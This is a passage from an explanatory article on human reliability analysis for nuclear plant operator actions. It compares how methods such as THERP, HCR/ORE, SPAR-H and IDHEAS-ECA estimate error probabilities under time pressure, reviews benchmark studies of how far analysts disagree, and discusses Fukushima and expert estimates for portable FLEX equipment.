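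The analyst also needs to know when the cue occurs. If the cue is an alarm, the simulation can predict when the reading will cross the threshold that triggers it. If the cue is a step in a procedure, its timing depends on how quickly the crew gets there, so a slow crew loses time both before and after the cue. Suppose a crew in the 30-minute case works at two-thirds of the typical speed, so it needs 24 minutes after the cue instead of 16. With an alarm at minute 5, it finishes at minute 29, just in time. If the cue is a procedure step that a typical crew reaches at minute 5, the slow crew reaches it at minute 7.5 and finishes at minute 31.5, which is too late.

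Analysts estimate the time required by walking through the task at the plant, talking it through with operators, reviewing simulator records and timing demonstrations. Much of this time is spent on things other than the action itself. In one of the NRC's examples, a crew takes 24 minutes to protect a cooling-water system from a fire. Detecting and locating the fire takes 5 minutes, and summoning, briefing and sending out two operators takes another 7, so half the time passes before anyone starts work on the cooling system.

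A single timing gives little information about slower crews, so the NRC advises analysts to estimate a range of times and the share of crews that would finish by each end of it. In its example, starting a portable generator takes 30 minutes, but less experienced staff might need 40. If half of all crews finish within 30 minutes and 95 percent within 40, and the times are lognormal, sigma is about 0.17. That is a narrow spread for work outside the control room, where the NRC expects times to vary more than they do inside it.

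### How much margin is enough?

The simplest comparison uses the time margin, which is 56 percent in the 30-minute case. The NRC's 2007 guide says there should be enough extra time to cover uncertainties but does not set a minimum margin. It does describe a minimum proposed by a panel of six experts, who met twice in 2004 to support the rule that the NRC later dropped. The panel concluded that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time, a margin of 100 percent.

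The panel worked through imaginary fires and estimated how much longer each task might take than in a demonstration:

| Task | Time in the demonstration | Experts' estimates for a real fire |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling fuses to keep relief valves closed | 9 minutes | 18 to 27 minutes |
| Protecting the cooling-water system | 24 minutes | 28 to 46 minutes |
| The same task after the fire has closed three valves | 32 minutes | 43 to 60 minutes |

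The extra time was for delays that a demonstration tends to miss, such as a stiff handwheel, a faulty radio, water on the floor or discomfort in a breathing mask. The panel also wanted time for correcting mistakes. These figures are judgements, because a search had found no data that applied directly to such actions. For the fuses, the experts' first estimates ranged from 10 to 39 minutes and moved closer together only after the experts discussed their reasons. They may have learned from one another, but the NRC acknowledges that panels can also lose minority views or follow a dominant member.

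The 30-minute case fails the panel's standard because doubling 16 minutes gives 32, and the crew has only 25. The NRC says plants need not always show a factor of two, so a reviewer could still accept a smaller margin if there are good reasons for it.

The same margin can also give different levels of reliability, depending on how much crews' times vary and which crew gives the demonstration. If times are lognormal with a sigma of 0.28 and the demonstration crew is typical, about 0.7 percent of crews take more than twice the demonstrated time. With a sigma of 0.5, about 8 percent do. If the demonstration crew is faster than three-quarters of the others, 3.6 percent of crews take more than twice its time even with a sigma of 0.28.

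The NRC accepts that a yes-or-no test may not work when an action is complex and people have tens of minutes at most to complete it. The 30-minute case nearly fits that description.

### Two distributions instead of two numbers

The probabilistic comparison asks how often the time required exceeds the time available. For each possible time available, t, the analyst takes the probability that a crew needs longer than t, and weights it by how likely that t is:

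P_t = ∫ [1 − F(t)] g(t) dt

F(t) is the probability that a crew finishes within t minutes, and g(t) is the probability density of the time available. If both times are lognormal and independent, the integral reduces to

P_t = 1 − Φ( ln(A/R) / √(sigma_A² + sigma_R²) )

A is the median time available and R is the median time required. If the time available is known exactly, sigma_A is zero and the expression becomes the HCR/ORE formula applied to the whole action.

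In the 30-minute case, ln(25/16) is 0.446. With a sigma of 0.28 for the time required and exactly 25 minutes available, P_t is about 0.055. If the time available also has a sigma of 0.2, P_t rises to about 0.10, even though the median margin is still 56 percent.

The NRC works through a case in which half of all crews finish within 20 minutes and 95 percent within 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35.

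| Assumption about the time available | P_t |
|---|---|
| Exactly 30 minutes | 0.00013 |
| Lognormal | 0.0029 |
| Gamma | 0.0029 |
| Normal | 0.0059 |
| Weibull | 0.025 |

Compared with using a lognormal curve for the time available, treating that time as exactly known lowers the estimated error probability by a factor of more than twenty. Using a Weibull curve, which puts more probability on short times, raises it almost ninefold. The NRC says there is too little information to recommend any particular shape, and suggests starting with the lognormal and then trying the others. An analyst who reports only the first result could therefore be off by a factor of ten because of the assumed shape alone.

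The low probabilities in this example also depend on a narrow spread of crew times, with a sigma of 0.11. A sigma of 0.28 would raise the lognormal result from 0.0029 to about 0.085.

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warn in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* that a single figure for the time required also hides how much crews vary. In the 30-minute case, with a sigma of 0.28, the mean time required is 16.6 minutes, well under the 25 minutes available, but the 95th percentile is 25.4 minutes, slightly over. An analyst who used the mean would therefore consider the action comfortable, while one who used the 95th percentile would reject it.

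The researchers also separate two reasons why times differ. Some crews are faster than others, and further study can't remove that variation. Conditions such as poor procedures or bad weather can slow every crew, and an analyst can learn which of them apply. The researchers' general distribution for control room actions covers the variation between crews, and the analyst adjusts it for the conditions.

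### Choosing the spread

The NRC's default sigma of 0.28 comes from the same laboratory's analysis of EPRI's simulator experiments, in which the lognormal curve fitted better than the alternatives. An analyst who has estimated a typical time uses it as the median. If the estimate is deliberately cautious and represents the 95th percentile, the analyst divides it by 1.585 to find the median.

Analysts therefore need to know whether a time estimate is typical or one that most crews would beat. In the 30-minute case, if 16 minutes is the typical time, P_t is 0.055. If it is the time by which 95 percent of crews finish, the median is about 10 minutes and P_t is only 0.0006. When an interviewer writes down only "16 minutes", the probability is uncertain by a factor of about 90.

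The default may also be too narrow. EPRI's average sigmas from these experiments, sorted by type of cue, ranged from 0.38 to 0.77. Part of the difference could be that EPRI measured the time to respond, while the laboratory used the time to complete the action, which varies less when execution time is fairly constant. This distinction also affects the 30-minute case. The earlier calculation fixed execution at 10 minutes and applied a sigma of 0.5 to the diagnosis alone, which gave 0.03. Applying the same sigma to all 16 minutes gives 0.19.

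Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, reports that crews' times vary most for short control room actions, such as those under 20 minutes. In EPRI's data, the error factor for crews' times reaches 6. For long actions, he considers an error factor of 2 a reasonable bound. The NRC's default corresponds to an error factor of 1.585.

| Spread of time required | Sigma | P_t with exactly 25 minutes available | P_t if time available has a sigma of 0.2 |
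|---|---|---|---|
| NRC default | 0.28 | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| Error factor of 2 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Error factor of 2.3 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Error factor of 6 | 1.09 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

At 16 minutes, the action belongs to the group with the larger variation, so 0.055 is probably towards the low end. The table also suggests that another simulation run is worthwhile if crews differ little, because uncertainty about the plant then nearly doubles the result. If crews differ a lot, the analyst would learn more by timing some of them.

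Better data may narrow the range for control room actions. In *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis*, Yang, Boring and Park study time distributions for the small steps in operators' tasks. Two of the 27 tables in the NRC's human reliability collection cover the spread of completion times, but these hold only a small part of the data NRC researchers have gathered. Chang found very little timing data for work outside the control room, where many fire actions take place.

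Chang also recommends using a fixed value for the time available as an interim solution in conventional risk assessments, despite the NRC's warning that this underestimates P_t. He recommends it because operators' actions change the time available. For example, a crew that reduces the flow of water to a steam generator delays its overfilling. A distribution drawn up in advance cannot easily represent this, and Chang thinks simulations in which the crew and the plant respond to each other would suit the problem better. In the meantime, analysts can at least calculate P_t for a pessimistic time available as well as for the best estimate.

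The NRC has also applied the calculation beyond reactors, to "see-and-flee" scenarios in which people must notice a hazard and get away. In one of these, set in a confined space, they have 60 seconds.

### Errors by crews that have enough time

P_t covers only the probability that a crew acts too late, and the analyst estimates it assuming that crews work at a normal pace without complications. IDHEAS-ECA then combines it with P_c, the probability that a crew with enough time makes an error.

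To find P_c, the analyst breaks the action into as few critical tasks as possible, meaning tasks whose failure would make the whole action fail. Each task can fail in up to five ways, from missing the information to poor coordination with another team. For each kind of failure that applies,

P = base probability × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / recovery factor.

The base probability of error depends on how familiar the scenario is, how complex the task is, and whether the information is available and reliable. Each of the other 17 performance shaping factors, including time pressure, has a weight, w, and adds w − 1 to a multiplier that starts at 1. If the base probability is 0.001 and two factors have weights of 2 and 5, the result is 0.001 × (1 + 1 + 4) = 0.006. Multiplying the weights, as HEART does, would give 0.01.

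The recovery factor is normally 1. Analysts can raise it if the crew has a specific opportunity to notice and correct the error, but the NRC gives no standard values. It also warns that the base probabilities come from people who checked their own or each other's work, so crediting such checks would count them twice.

Baweja and colleagues reviewed the basis for this formula for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They approached nine developers and researchers of human reliability methods and interviewed eight. None of the methods they examined divided factors into a base group and a modifying group as IDHEAS-ECA does, and existing data neither supported the division nor ruled it out. Published studies supported adding the effects of the modifying factors, but most of the developers believed that factors influence one another, which could justify multiplying the effects. Baweja and colleagues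 recommended experiments that vary three factors at a time. Their review concerned P_c and did not test the calculation of P_t.

Keeping P_t and P_c separate shows which problem to fix. In the 30-minute case, a P_t of 0.055 and an illustrative P_c of 0.01 give a total of about 0.065. Halving P_c with better displays would reduce the total only to 0.06. Storing the tools beside the equipment might cut execution from 10 minutes to 7. With the same sigma, P_t would then fall to 0.01 and the total to about 0.02.

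The separation is less clean in the data. Time required should mean the time a crew needs if it makes no errors, but Chang notes that the recorded times include crews that made errors, such as starting the wrong procedure and later returning to the right one. Their times widen the distribution used to estimate P_t, and their errors may be counted again in P_c. Analysts also assume that crews work at a normal pace, but a crew that knows it is running late may speed up and finish in time while making more mistakes. P_t would then be too high, and P_c would be too low unless the analyst had allowed for the time pressure.

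### Optimistic estimates

All of this depends on the median time required, and people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. The NRC found that operators took longer than expected in actual events and inspections, though sometimes only slightly. In the worst case it mentions, staff estimated that they would need 30 minutes to align, start and control an emergency water injection system, a complex job that took nearly 90 minutes in a fairly realistic demonstration. The THERP handbook likewise warns that judgement-based estimates are often too low, and that being too low by a factor of two should not be surprising.

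This evidence consists of only one extreme example, some general experience and a rule of thumb, and it does not show how often estimates are wrong or by how much. Even so, an error of this size would matter more than the other uncertainties. If the 16 minutes in the 30-minute case were a guess and the true median were 32, about 81 percent of crews would be late instead of 5.5 percent, at a sigma of 0.28.

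Widening the distribution only partly solves the problem. An analyst could treat the median as uncertain, with an error factor of 2, which raises P_t from 0.055 to about 0.19. But this assumes that an estimate is equally likely to be too long or too short, and the NRC's examples all suggest estimates that are too short.

Timing a demonstration is better than asking for an estimate, provided the demonstration is hard enough. The NRC's panel advised plants not to pick their most recently trained crew and let it prepare. Operators should start from as far away as reasonable, wear breathing apparatus if they would need it in a real fire, and carry out all the linked actions together. Some differences from a real fire are unavoidable, since a plant cannot fill a corridor with smoke, and operators may have to pretend to turn a valve that must stay open while the reactor is running. Often only one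 crew gives the demonstration.

Outside reviewers may find it hard to check the result. Hunter and colleagues report that limited access to plant-specific data has made these analyses difficult and slow for NRC staff. A reviewer may have to rely on times supplied by the plant seeking credit for the action.

Automatic records could make such checks easier. In *InSight-R*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) logged people's actions in a simulated digital control room and identified sequences of steps that took unusually long and those with frequent errors. A plant that kept similar logs during routine training could compare its crews' time estimates with their actual times, at least for work done at a screen.

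## How much do analysts disagree about the same action?

Two analysts may give different probabilities for the same action because they use different methods or apply the same method differently. The table collects the earlier results for the 30-minute case, including a main estimate for each method and other values an analyst could reach from the same facts.

| Method | Main estimate | Other estimates | What the analyst would judge differently |
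|---|---|---|---|
| THERP, nominal curve (diagnosis only) | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.3 | How well crews have rehearsed the event |
| HCR/ORE (diagnosis only) | 0.05 | 0.008 to 0.12 | What kind of cue prompts the action |
| HEART | 0.018 | 0.003 to 0.96 | The type of task, and how short time is |
| SPAR-H | 0.011 | 0.10 | Whether time is nominal or barely adequate |
| IDHEAS-ECA | 0.065 | 0.011 to 0.35 | How much crews vary, and whether 16 minutes is a typical or a cautious figure |

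The methods' main estimates differ by a factor of about seven. Within a single method, the analyst's judgements can change the result by more than that, from a factor of nine for SPAR-H to more than 300 for HEART. These ranges assume extreme choices, though, and real analysts might mostly choose similar values. Researchers have tested this by giving the same actions to several teams.

### The Ispra benchmark

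The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, organised an early exercise of this kind. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) describes how fifteen teams from eleven countries analysed two cases at a nuclear plant, one involving routine testing and maintenance and the other an emergency.

The organisers ran the maintenance case three times, with less freedom for the teams each time. At first the teams chose their own methods and divided the work so differently that nobody could compare their results. The organisers then specified two failures and told everyone to use THERP and SLIM, a method in which experts rate the conditions that affect performance, but the estimates still varied widely. In the last round, the organisers supplied a complete model of one failure, and the teams only had to quantify it. Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008),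 in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, report that the spread narrowed but remained considerable. Some teams had used different THERP tables, and others different rows of the same table.

In the emergency, the plant lost its outside power supply, and the water in the steam generators would reach a critical level in 40 minutes. Many teams used the HCR model for the diagnosis, and its results varied more than THERP's, which is not surprising because HCR's users must first choose between three very different curves.

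Even when the teams worked from the same model of a failure, their estimates often differed by several powers of ten. The comparison may exaggerate the disagreement because it used single figures and ignored their uncertainty ranges, some of which may have overlapped. The organisers also didn't record how experienced the teams were with SLIM, so inexperience may explain part of the spread.

### Kirwan's thirty assessors

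In a study published in 1996 and 1997, Barry Kirwan compared analysts' estimates with recorded error rates. He chose 30 tasks, and the error rates for all but one had been observed in plants or simulators. He recruited 30 assessors, who each had two days to make their estimates. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, another method from the British nuclear industry.

On average, 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the recorded rate. The figure for individual assessors ranged from 60 to 87 percent, according to *Estimating the impact of label design*, a paper that applies HEART to medication errors. The estimates of 23 of the 30 assessors correlated significantly with the recorded rates. The assessors judged their own accuracy poorly and were overconfident about as often as underconfident.

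Boring and colleagues regard this as highly precise, but a factor of ten in either direction is a wide range. If the true probability in the 30-minute case were 0.05, any estimate from 0.005 to 0.5 would count as a success. If 72 percent of estimates were within a factor of ten, and assessors' errors were lognormal, independent and centred on the true value, two assessors of the same task would typically differ by a factor of about eight, and one pair in eight would differ by more than a factor of 100.

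The tasks were also mostly maintenance work, and Kirwan left out actions that require reasoning from first principles. His results are therefore weak evidence about diagnosis in an emergency. THERP's users had trouble with the few diagnostic tasks he included, and HEART's users disagreed about which generic task type to choose.

### Nine teams and four crews

The NRC sponsored the US HRA Empirical Study partly to separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. An earlier international study, which compared analysts' predictions with the performance of crews at the Halden laboratory in Norway, could not do this because only one of its methods was used by more than one team. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) gives the full account, and *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) summarises the results.

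Nine teams took part. Two used SPAR-H, two used ASEP, and two used ATHEANA, in which analysts write a narrative of how an accident could lead a crew to make errors. Another two used EPRI's approach, which combines HCR/ORE with decision trees for the causes of error, and the last team used a hybrid. All the teams could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the training staff. Four crews of five licensed operators worked through the accidents in the plant's simulator, although only three crews provided results for the easiest accident.

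| Situation | Crews that failed | Difficulty as the researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of cooling water and seal water for the reactor coolant pumps | 4 of 4 | Very difficult |
| Ruptured steam generator tube after a total loss of feedwater | 3 of 4 | Difficult |
| Total loss of feedwater | 0 of 4 | Fairly difficult to difficult |
| Ruptured tube with no other complications | 0 of 3 | Easy |

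Most teams correctly ranked the actions by difficulty, apart from some confusion over the order of the two hardest. For most actions, estimates from teams using the same method were within about a factor of ten of each other. One HCR/ORE estimate was further out because the team had misunderstood what counted as failure. The SPAR-H teams agreed less than the others.

This is better than the Ispra result, but estimates from a larger group would spread further than those from two teams. If the logarithms of the estimates follow a normal distribution, the range among ten teams is on average about 2.7 times the gap between two, measured on a log scale. A typical gap of a factor of five would then become a range of about a factor of 80.

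Liao and colleagues suggest several reasons for the improvement. Some analysts had taken part in the international study and most knew its results, the teams may have understood American crews better than foreign ones, and the plant visits probably helped. Taylor (2014), in *Improving Scenario Analysis for HRA*, reports that the teams' diaries still showed large differences in expertise, time spent and how they collected information. Some participants had never done a human reliability analysis before.

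Every team rated the uncomplicated tube rupture as the easiest action, but a couple of estimates were far lower than the rest. Liao and colleagues conclude that analysts have no agreed baseline for good conditions. This is a problem for ordinary risk assessments, which include many actions easier than the ones in the study.

### Six minutes on the timeline

Much of the disagreement between analysts using the same method came from decisions the method left to them. For an action with a deadline, the most important of these is often the timeline. Analysts must decide which steps of the procedure to count, how long each takes, and how much time to allow for distractions, delays and competing tasks.

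Suppose two analysts study the 30-minute case and agree that the crew has 25 minutes after the cue. One counts only the essential steps and estimates 5 minutes for diagnosis and 9 for execution. The other adds a crew briefing and a delay in finding tools, and estimates 8 and 12. Subtracting execution time from the 25 minutes leaves 16 minutes available for diagnosis in the first analysis and 13 in the second.

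| Estimate | Shorter timeline (14 minutes required) | Longer timeline (20 minutes required) |
|---|---|---|
| THERP, nominal median | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| HCR/ORE, with a sigma of 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| SPAR-H | 0.011 | 0.011 or 0.10 |
| IDHEAS-ECA, P_t with a sigma of 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

The six minutes change the HCR/ORE and IDHEAS-ECA results about tenfold. In HCR/ORE, the longer timeline both raises the median diagnosis time and reduces the time left for diagnosis. THERP's result merely doubles, because its curve depends only on the time left. In SPAR-H, the longer timeline makes no difference unless the analyst decides that time is now barely adequate.

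Liao and colleagues also found that analysts disagreed about which performance shaping factor should cover a given problem, and about when a crew would correct its own mistakes. Some left out these corrections because they preferred a cautious estimate. Analysts tended to consider the thinking a crew needs for the initial diagnosis but not the thinking it needs later, while working through the procedure. Studying the accident in more detail usually improved their understanding of it, but not necessarily their estimate of the error probability.

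Other differences come from the methods themselves. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Ujita, 2024) applied THERP, EPRI's approach and IDHEAS to one failure event from each of two types of Japanese reactor. The three methods gave different probabilities in both cases. Part of the difference would remain even if analysts were better trained in each method, because THERP and EPRI's approach assign an error probability to each step of the execution, while IDHEAS treats a series of steps as one task.

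### What the choice of method did to one plant's risk

A disagreement about one action matters only if it changes the plant's overall risk or the priority of an improvement. In *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation*, Kancev and Hausherr (2025) tested for these effects in the full risk model of the Goesgen nuclear plant in Switzerland. For 25 operator actions, they replaced THERP's diagnosis curve with HCR/ORE but kept THERP for execution.

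The calculated frequency of core damage fell by about 33 percent. A drop of that size would take a plant's calculated risk from 20 percent above a regulatory limit to about 20 percent below it, even if its equipment, crews and procedures stayed the same.

Of the 25 individual probabilities, twelve fell, eleven rose and two stayed the same. The largest fall was about fourfold, from 0.014 to 0.0034, and the largest rise was almost twelvefold, from 0.0045 to 0.053. The total still fell, presumably because the actions whose error probabilities fell matter more to core damage. An analyst could not have predicted the direction of the total from the 25 probabilities alone.

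The median times explain much of the pattern because HCR/ORE, unlike THERP's curve, gives lower error probabilities for quick actions and higher ones for slow actions. Nearly all the clear falls were for actions with medians of less than two minutes, and the largest rise was for an action with a median of 111 minutes. That 111 minutes was partly a judgement, since Kancev and Hausherr started from 60 minutes and adjusted it upwards for stress and a less than ideal control interface.

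They describe the comparison as relatively rough, and it includes no observed failures that could show which result is closer to the truth. But the difference between the two results would affect decisions about training. The slow action would attract little attention under THERP, because eleven of the other 24 actions had higher error probabilities, compared with only three under HCR/ORE.

### Attempts to narrow the spread

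The obvious remedy is clearer guidance. Taylor planned a handbook on how to study an accident before calculating anything, because most methods tell analysts to do this without explaining how. NEA's *Establishing the Appropriate Attributes in Current Human Reliability Assessment Techniques* (2015) sets out the qualities a good method should have and rates existing methods against them, to help regulators judge which are suitable. The last round at Ispra suggests that guidance can't remove all disagreement, since the teams still disagreed when they only had to choose a number. But guidance on which table to use would have reduced their disagreement.

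The NRC and EPRI built a more structured method, IDHEAS At-Power, partly to make analysts more consistent. The analyst selects from 15 ways a crew can fail, then answers yes-or-no questions about each one selected. Every path through the questions leads to a probability that experts set in advance. *Testing the Internal At-Power Application of the IDHEAS HRA Method* (Liao, Morrow and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in which four newly trained teams and the project's own team analysed five actions.

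| Action | Time allowed | Spread among the five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a ruptured steam generator and control the pressure | About 3 hours | About 100 times |
| Start emergency cooling despite a misleading flow reading | 45 minutes | About 10 times |
| Restore cooling to the pump seals | About 19 minutes | About 10 times |
| Stop the pumps after they lose seal cooling | About 19 minutes | About 10 times |
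| Reduce reactor pressure during a small leak | At least 2 hours | About 1,000 times |

The teams disagreed most about the two actions with the most time. The trial left out the method's analysis of uncertainty in timing, so these differences came from other judgements, including which kinds of failure were credible and whether the crew would recover. The estimates for the 19-minute actions could well have differed more if the trial had included that analysis.

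Liao and colleagues found no strong evidence of consistency between analysts. In the case with the misleading reading, all five teams agreed on the most likely kind of failure, but small differences in their answers changed the probability tenfold. For stopping the pumps, two teams reached almost the same number although the teams did not agree on the main reasons for failure. The structure made it easy to trace where analyses diverged, so a reviewer could at least tell which assumption to question. Most teams needed about 38 hours per action but expected to need 16 to 24 with practice.

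The teams wrote down what they expected before seeing the calculated probabilities, and in most cases the probabilities matched their expectations. Liao and colleagues consider this a strength of the method, because it means the method can reflect an analyst's understanding of the accident. But it also means that analysts who understand an accident differently will get different probabilities.

Language models could make part of the work faster and more uniform. *KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to break a task into parts and match it to entries in the NRC's IDHEAS-DATA collection. An expert reviews the match, and the program then looks up the error rate. The program took less than 150 seconds, much faster than a doctoral student classifying the same task by hand.

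Xiao and colleagues tested the system on 96 entries from the collection. After seeing five examples, the model included the right performance shaping factor among its first five suggestions in 72 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the category. Newer models would probably do better, but a list of five suggestions can still leave the expert with a large choice. Six sample entries in the paper have error rates from 0.00035 to 0.5. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether several analysts using the system would agree, or whether its estimates match how real crews perform.

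### Agreement without accuracy

If every analyst used the same model and instructions, their estimates might agree almost perfectly and still be wrong. In the US study, many teams made the same mistake of underestimating the difficulty of the pump-cooling accident that all four crews failed to handle. At Ispra, THERP and SLIM gave similar results partly because some teams had used THERP's values to calibrate SLIM.

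For this reason, the international study emphasised comparing predictions with crews' performance rather than with one another, as Boring, Forester and colleagues explain in *Lessons learned on benchmarking from the international human reliability analysis empirical study*. Small samples limit what such comparisons can show. If none of four crews fails, the statistical method used in the US study gives a 90 percent range for the failure probability of about 0.0005 to 0.36, so two estimates that differ by a factor of 700 could both fit the result.

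An estimate can also be close to the observed error rate when the judges behind it are wrong about what causes the errors. In an experiment by Zimolong, which Boring and colleagues review, 48 people ran a simulated factory and had to shut down machines in time for maintenance. They failed with a probability of 0.029. THERP gave 0.016 or 0.024, depending on the multiplier, and SLIM gave 0.037, so both were close. But the judges who supplied the SLIM ratings, none of them experts in the method, expected the number of tasks to matter most. Motivation and the amount of information to process had larger effects, so a manager who relied on the judges' ratings would have started by reducing the number of tasks instead of addressing either of those.

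## Do the estimates hold in accidents nobody designed for?

Engineers design a nuclear plant to withstand a defined set of accidents, known as its design basis, but an extreme flood or earthquake can exceed it. The methods described so far work best within the design basis, where an alarm alerts the crew, a procedure lists the steps and a simulation shows how much time the crew has. Boring and colleagues note that analysts use conventional methods with risk models that stop at core damage, and that the methods would need significant modification for simulations of what happens after core damage.

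### What was missing at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut off nearly all its electricity. Three of its reactors melted down over the following days.

Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which cools the reactor without pumps. The power failure disabled the instruments that would have shown whether it was working. Until late that evening, the site's emergency centre believed it was working, although it had practically stopped. A standard analysis counts the available time from a cue, and here there was none. In the 30-minute case, the equivalent would be a crew that never receives the alarm at minute 5 and so doesn't start a diagnosis in the 15 minutes allowed for it.

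Workers also had to vent the reactor containment to relieve the pressure. Nobody had anticipated needing an air compressor to open the vent valve remotely, and finding one caused a significant delay, according to Xing, Kichline and colleagues (2020) in *Applying HRA to FLEX*, a report for the NRC. No procedure matched the situation, so an analyst who added up the times for the written steps would have left out the search for the compressor.

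The next afternoon, an explosion at Unit 1 damaged hoses that workers had laid to pump seawater into the reactor. They had to redo part of the work, which increased the time required while the time available was running out. Analysts usually estimate these two times separately, which makes sense only if the accident doesn't keep undoing work already done.

Trouble at one reactor, or the threat of more trouble, also disrupts work elsewhere on the site. Xing and colleagues mention that aftershocks often interrupted workers and that tsunami warnings affected the site superintendent's plans because he feared losing the seawater pumps.

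The people who make the decisions change too. Grinberg, Acuña and Giménez (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Modelling Approach for Human Actions in Emergency Management* that the control room manages an accident until the core is damaged, when a technical support centre becomes involved. In the Korean arrangement they describe, this centre takes over decisions for all the affected reactors, and an emergency centre outside the plant decides who gets the mobile equipment first. The guidelines for this phase are less prescriptive than emergency procedures and require people to weigh options, so an analyst can't simply break them down into steps and look up an error rate for each.

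Every handover of information also takes time and can go wrong. In one of the experts' examples in the NRC report, a listener could take the message "they are getting there in an hour" to mean that the job will be finished by then. In another, a field worker reports the flow through a pump to a control room operator who needs the flow into the reactor, which may be lower.

### Portable pumps and generators

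After the accident, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a loss of power and normal cooling that affects every reactor on a site at once. The order requires operators to respond in three phases, relying first on installed equipment, then on portable equipment stored at the site, and finally on equipment from support centres elsewhere. The American programme is called FLEX, short for diverse and flexible coping strategies. Korea's equivalent is MACST, or multi-barrier accident coping strategies.

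A typical FLEX generator is about as wide as a queen-sized bed and stands on a trailer. Someone has to decide to use it, tow it into position, run the cables, connect it in the right order and keep it going. FLEX's reliability therefore depends heavily on people working outside the control room.

Plant owners soon wanted credit for this equipment in their risk assessments, including for ordinary failures without a flood or earthquake. For example, a portable generator can serve as a backup when an emergency diesel generator is out of service for maintenance. But the NRC's analysts had been giving no credit for the use of portable equipment, which they treated as infeasible because methods such as SPAR-H did not cover it.

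The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thought the plans were optimistic. In a briefing on the lessons of Fukushima, UCS (2014) objected that the Pilgrim plant's plan assumed working instruments would guide operators to act in time, although none of the NRC's post-Fukushima reliability orders covered those instruments. The plan also assumed that operators would somehow have lowered the reactor pressure enough for the small portable pumps to work. An error probability for connecting the pump would account for neither problem.

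### Six experts and two blackouts

The NRC asked a panel of three people from the NRC and three from industry to estimate the error probabilities for FLEX equipment, because there were almost no records of people using it. The panel held five teleconferences and one workshop, and its estimates reflect the state of FLEX in about 2018.

The panel considered two accidents. In the first, on a fine day, the outside power supply fails while one of a plant's two emergency diesel generators is out of service, and the second generator fails later. In the second, a flood causes the blackout. It is dark and cold, debris blocks some routes, and some are under up to three feet of water. In both cases the batteries last four hours, nobody checks anyone else's work, and staff train only once every few years for the actions they would need to take.

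The table gives the averages of the experts' central estimates.

| Step | Fine day | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an extended loss of power within an hour | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Open 18 circuit breakers to save the batteries | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Transport the generator | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Connect and start the generator | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Operate the generator | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Transport the pump | 0.06 | 0.12 |
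| Connect the pump | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Start and operate the pump | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The fine-day figures for the generator and pump assume that one diesel generator is still running. The experts thought the figures would be two to five times as high if both diesel generators were lost.

The experts estimated the probability that the strategy as a whole would fail in a real event at between 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.51. The project team got 0.55 by combining the main actions. If all eight steps in the flood column are treated as independent, the probability of failure is about 0.69. At the experts' average, FLEX would roughly halve the calculated frequency of core damage in the accidents where the plant depends on it. Even at their lowest estimate, 0.3, FLEX would reduce that frequency only by a factor of about three.

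The experts assumed that the time was adequate, so these probabilities correspond to P_c in IDHEAS-ECA and do not include running out of time.

### Reluctance to give up on normal power

The highest figure in the table is for the decision to declare an extended loss of power, and it is higher on the fine day than in the flood. In the panel's example, the plant should declare one if electricity has been off for an hour and nobody expects it back within four. People on the site may not know when it will return. In a flood, they can at least look outside and see how bad things are. On a fine day, they might think they are close to repairing the diesel generator.

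Declaring also has drawbacks. The crew must then disconnect equipment from the batteries to make them last, which can ruin some of that equipment and make the diesel generators harder to restart. The plant must also rely on portable machines that the staff know less well. One expert expected the person in charge to wait the whole hour before declaring, hoping for better news.

Crews make this declaration in time in the simulator, but the panel doubted that they always would in a real accident. The experts compared making the declaration with abandoning a control room during a fire. At one plant that had a fire, the crews knew when they should leave but said they would stay until staying became physically impossible.

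### How much weight the panel's numbers can bear

The experts' estimates for the same action differed by up to a factor of ten. The experts gave low, central and high values for each action but did not say how likely the values in between were. Xing and colleagues call this a fundamental flaw. A risk assessment needs the mean, which nobody can calculate from three percentiles without assuming a shape for the rest of the distribution.

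The estimates were also partly tied to older methods, since two of the six experts used SPAR-H to anchor theirs. The project team did supply error rates from other work. Staff at German nuclear plants, for example, made an error about once in every 33 times they connected a cable between test equipment and a control cabinet. The panel's figure for connecting a generator in a flood is about five times as high. That seems reasonable given the dark, the water and the larger number of steps, but the German data cannot show whether the factor should be two or twenty.

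The experts' opinions depended heavily on how operators were trained. Some would have lowered their estimates of failure probability about tenfold if plants had included FLEX in their formal operator training programme. Others thought FLEX should receive no credit until plants did so. If the failure probability of every step in the flood column fell tenfold, the combined failure probability would fall from 0.69 to about 0.1.

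The estimates also depended on how failure was defined. The panel had to count the battery-saving action as a failure if the worker missed even one of the 18 breakers, though one expert objected that opening 17 would achieve most of the benefit. The figure of 0.06 is therefore the probability of missing at least one breaker, and the probability of losing the batteries too early could be much lower.

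### From no credit to some

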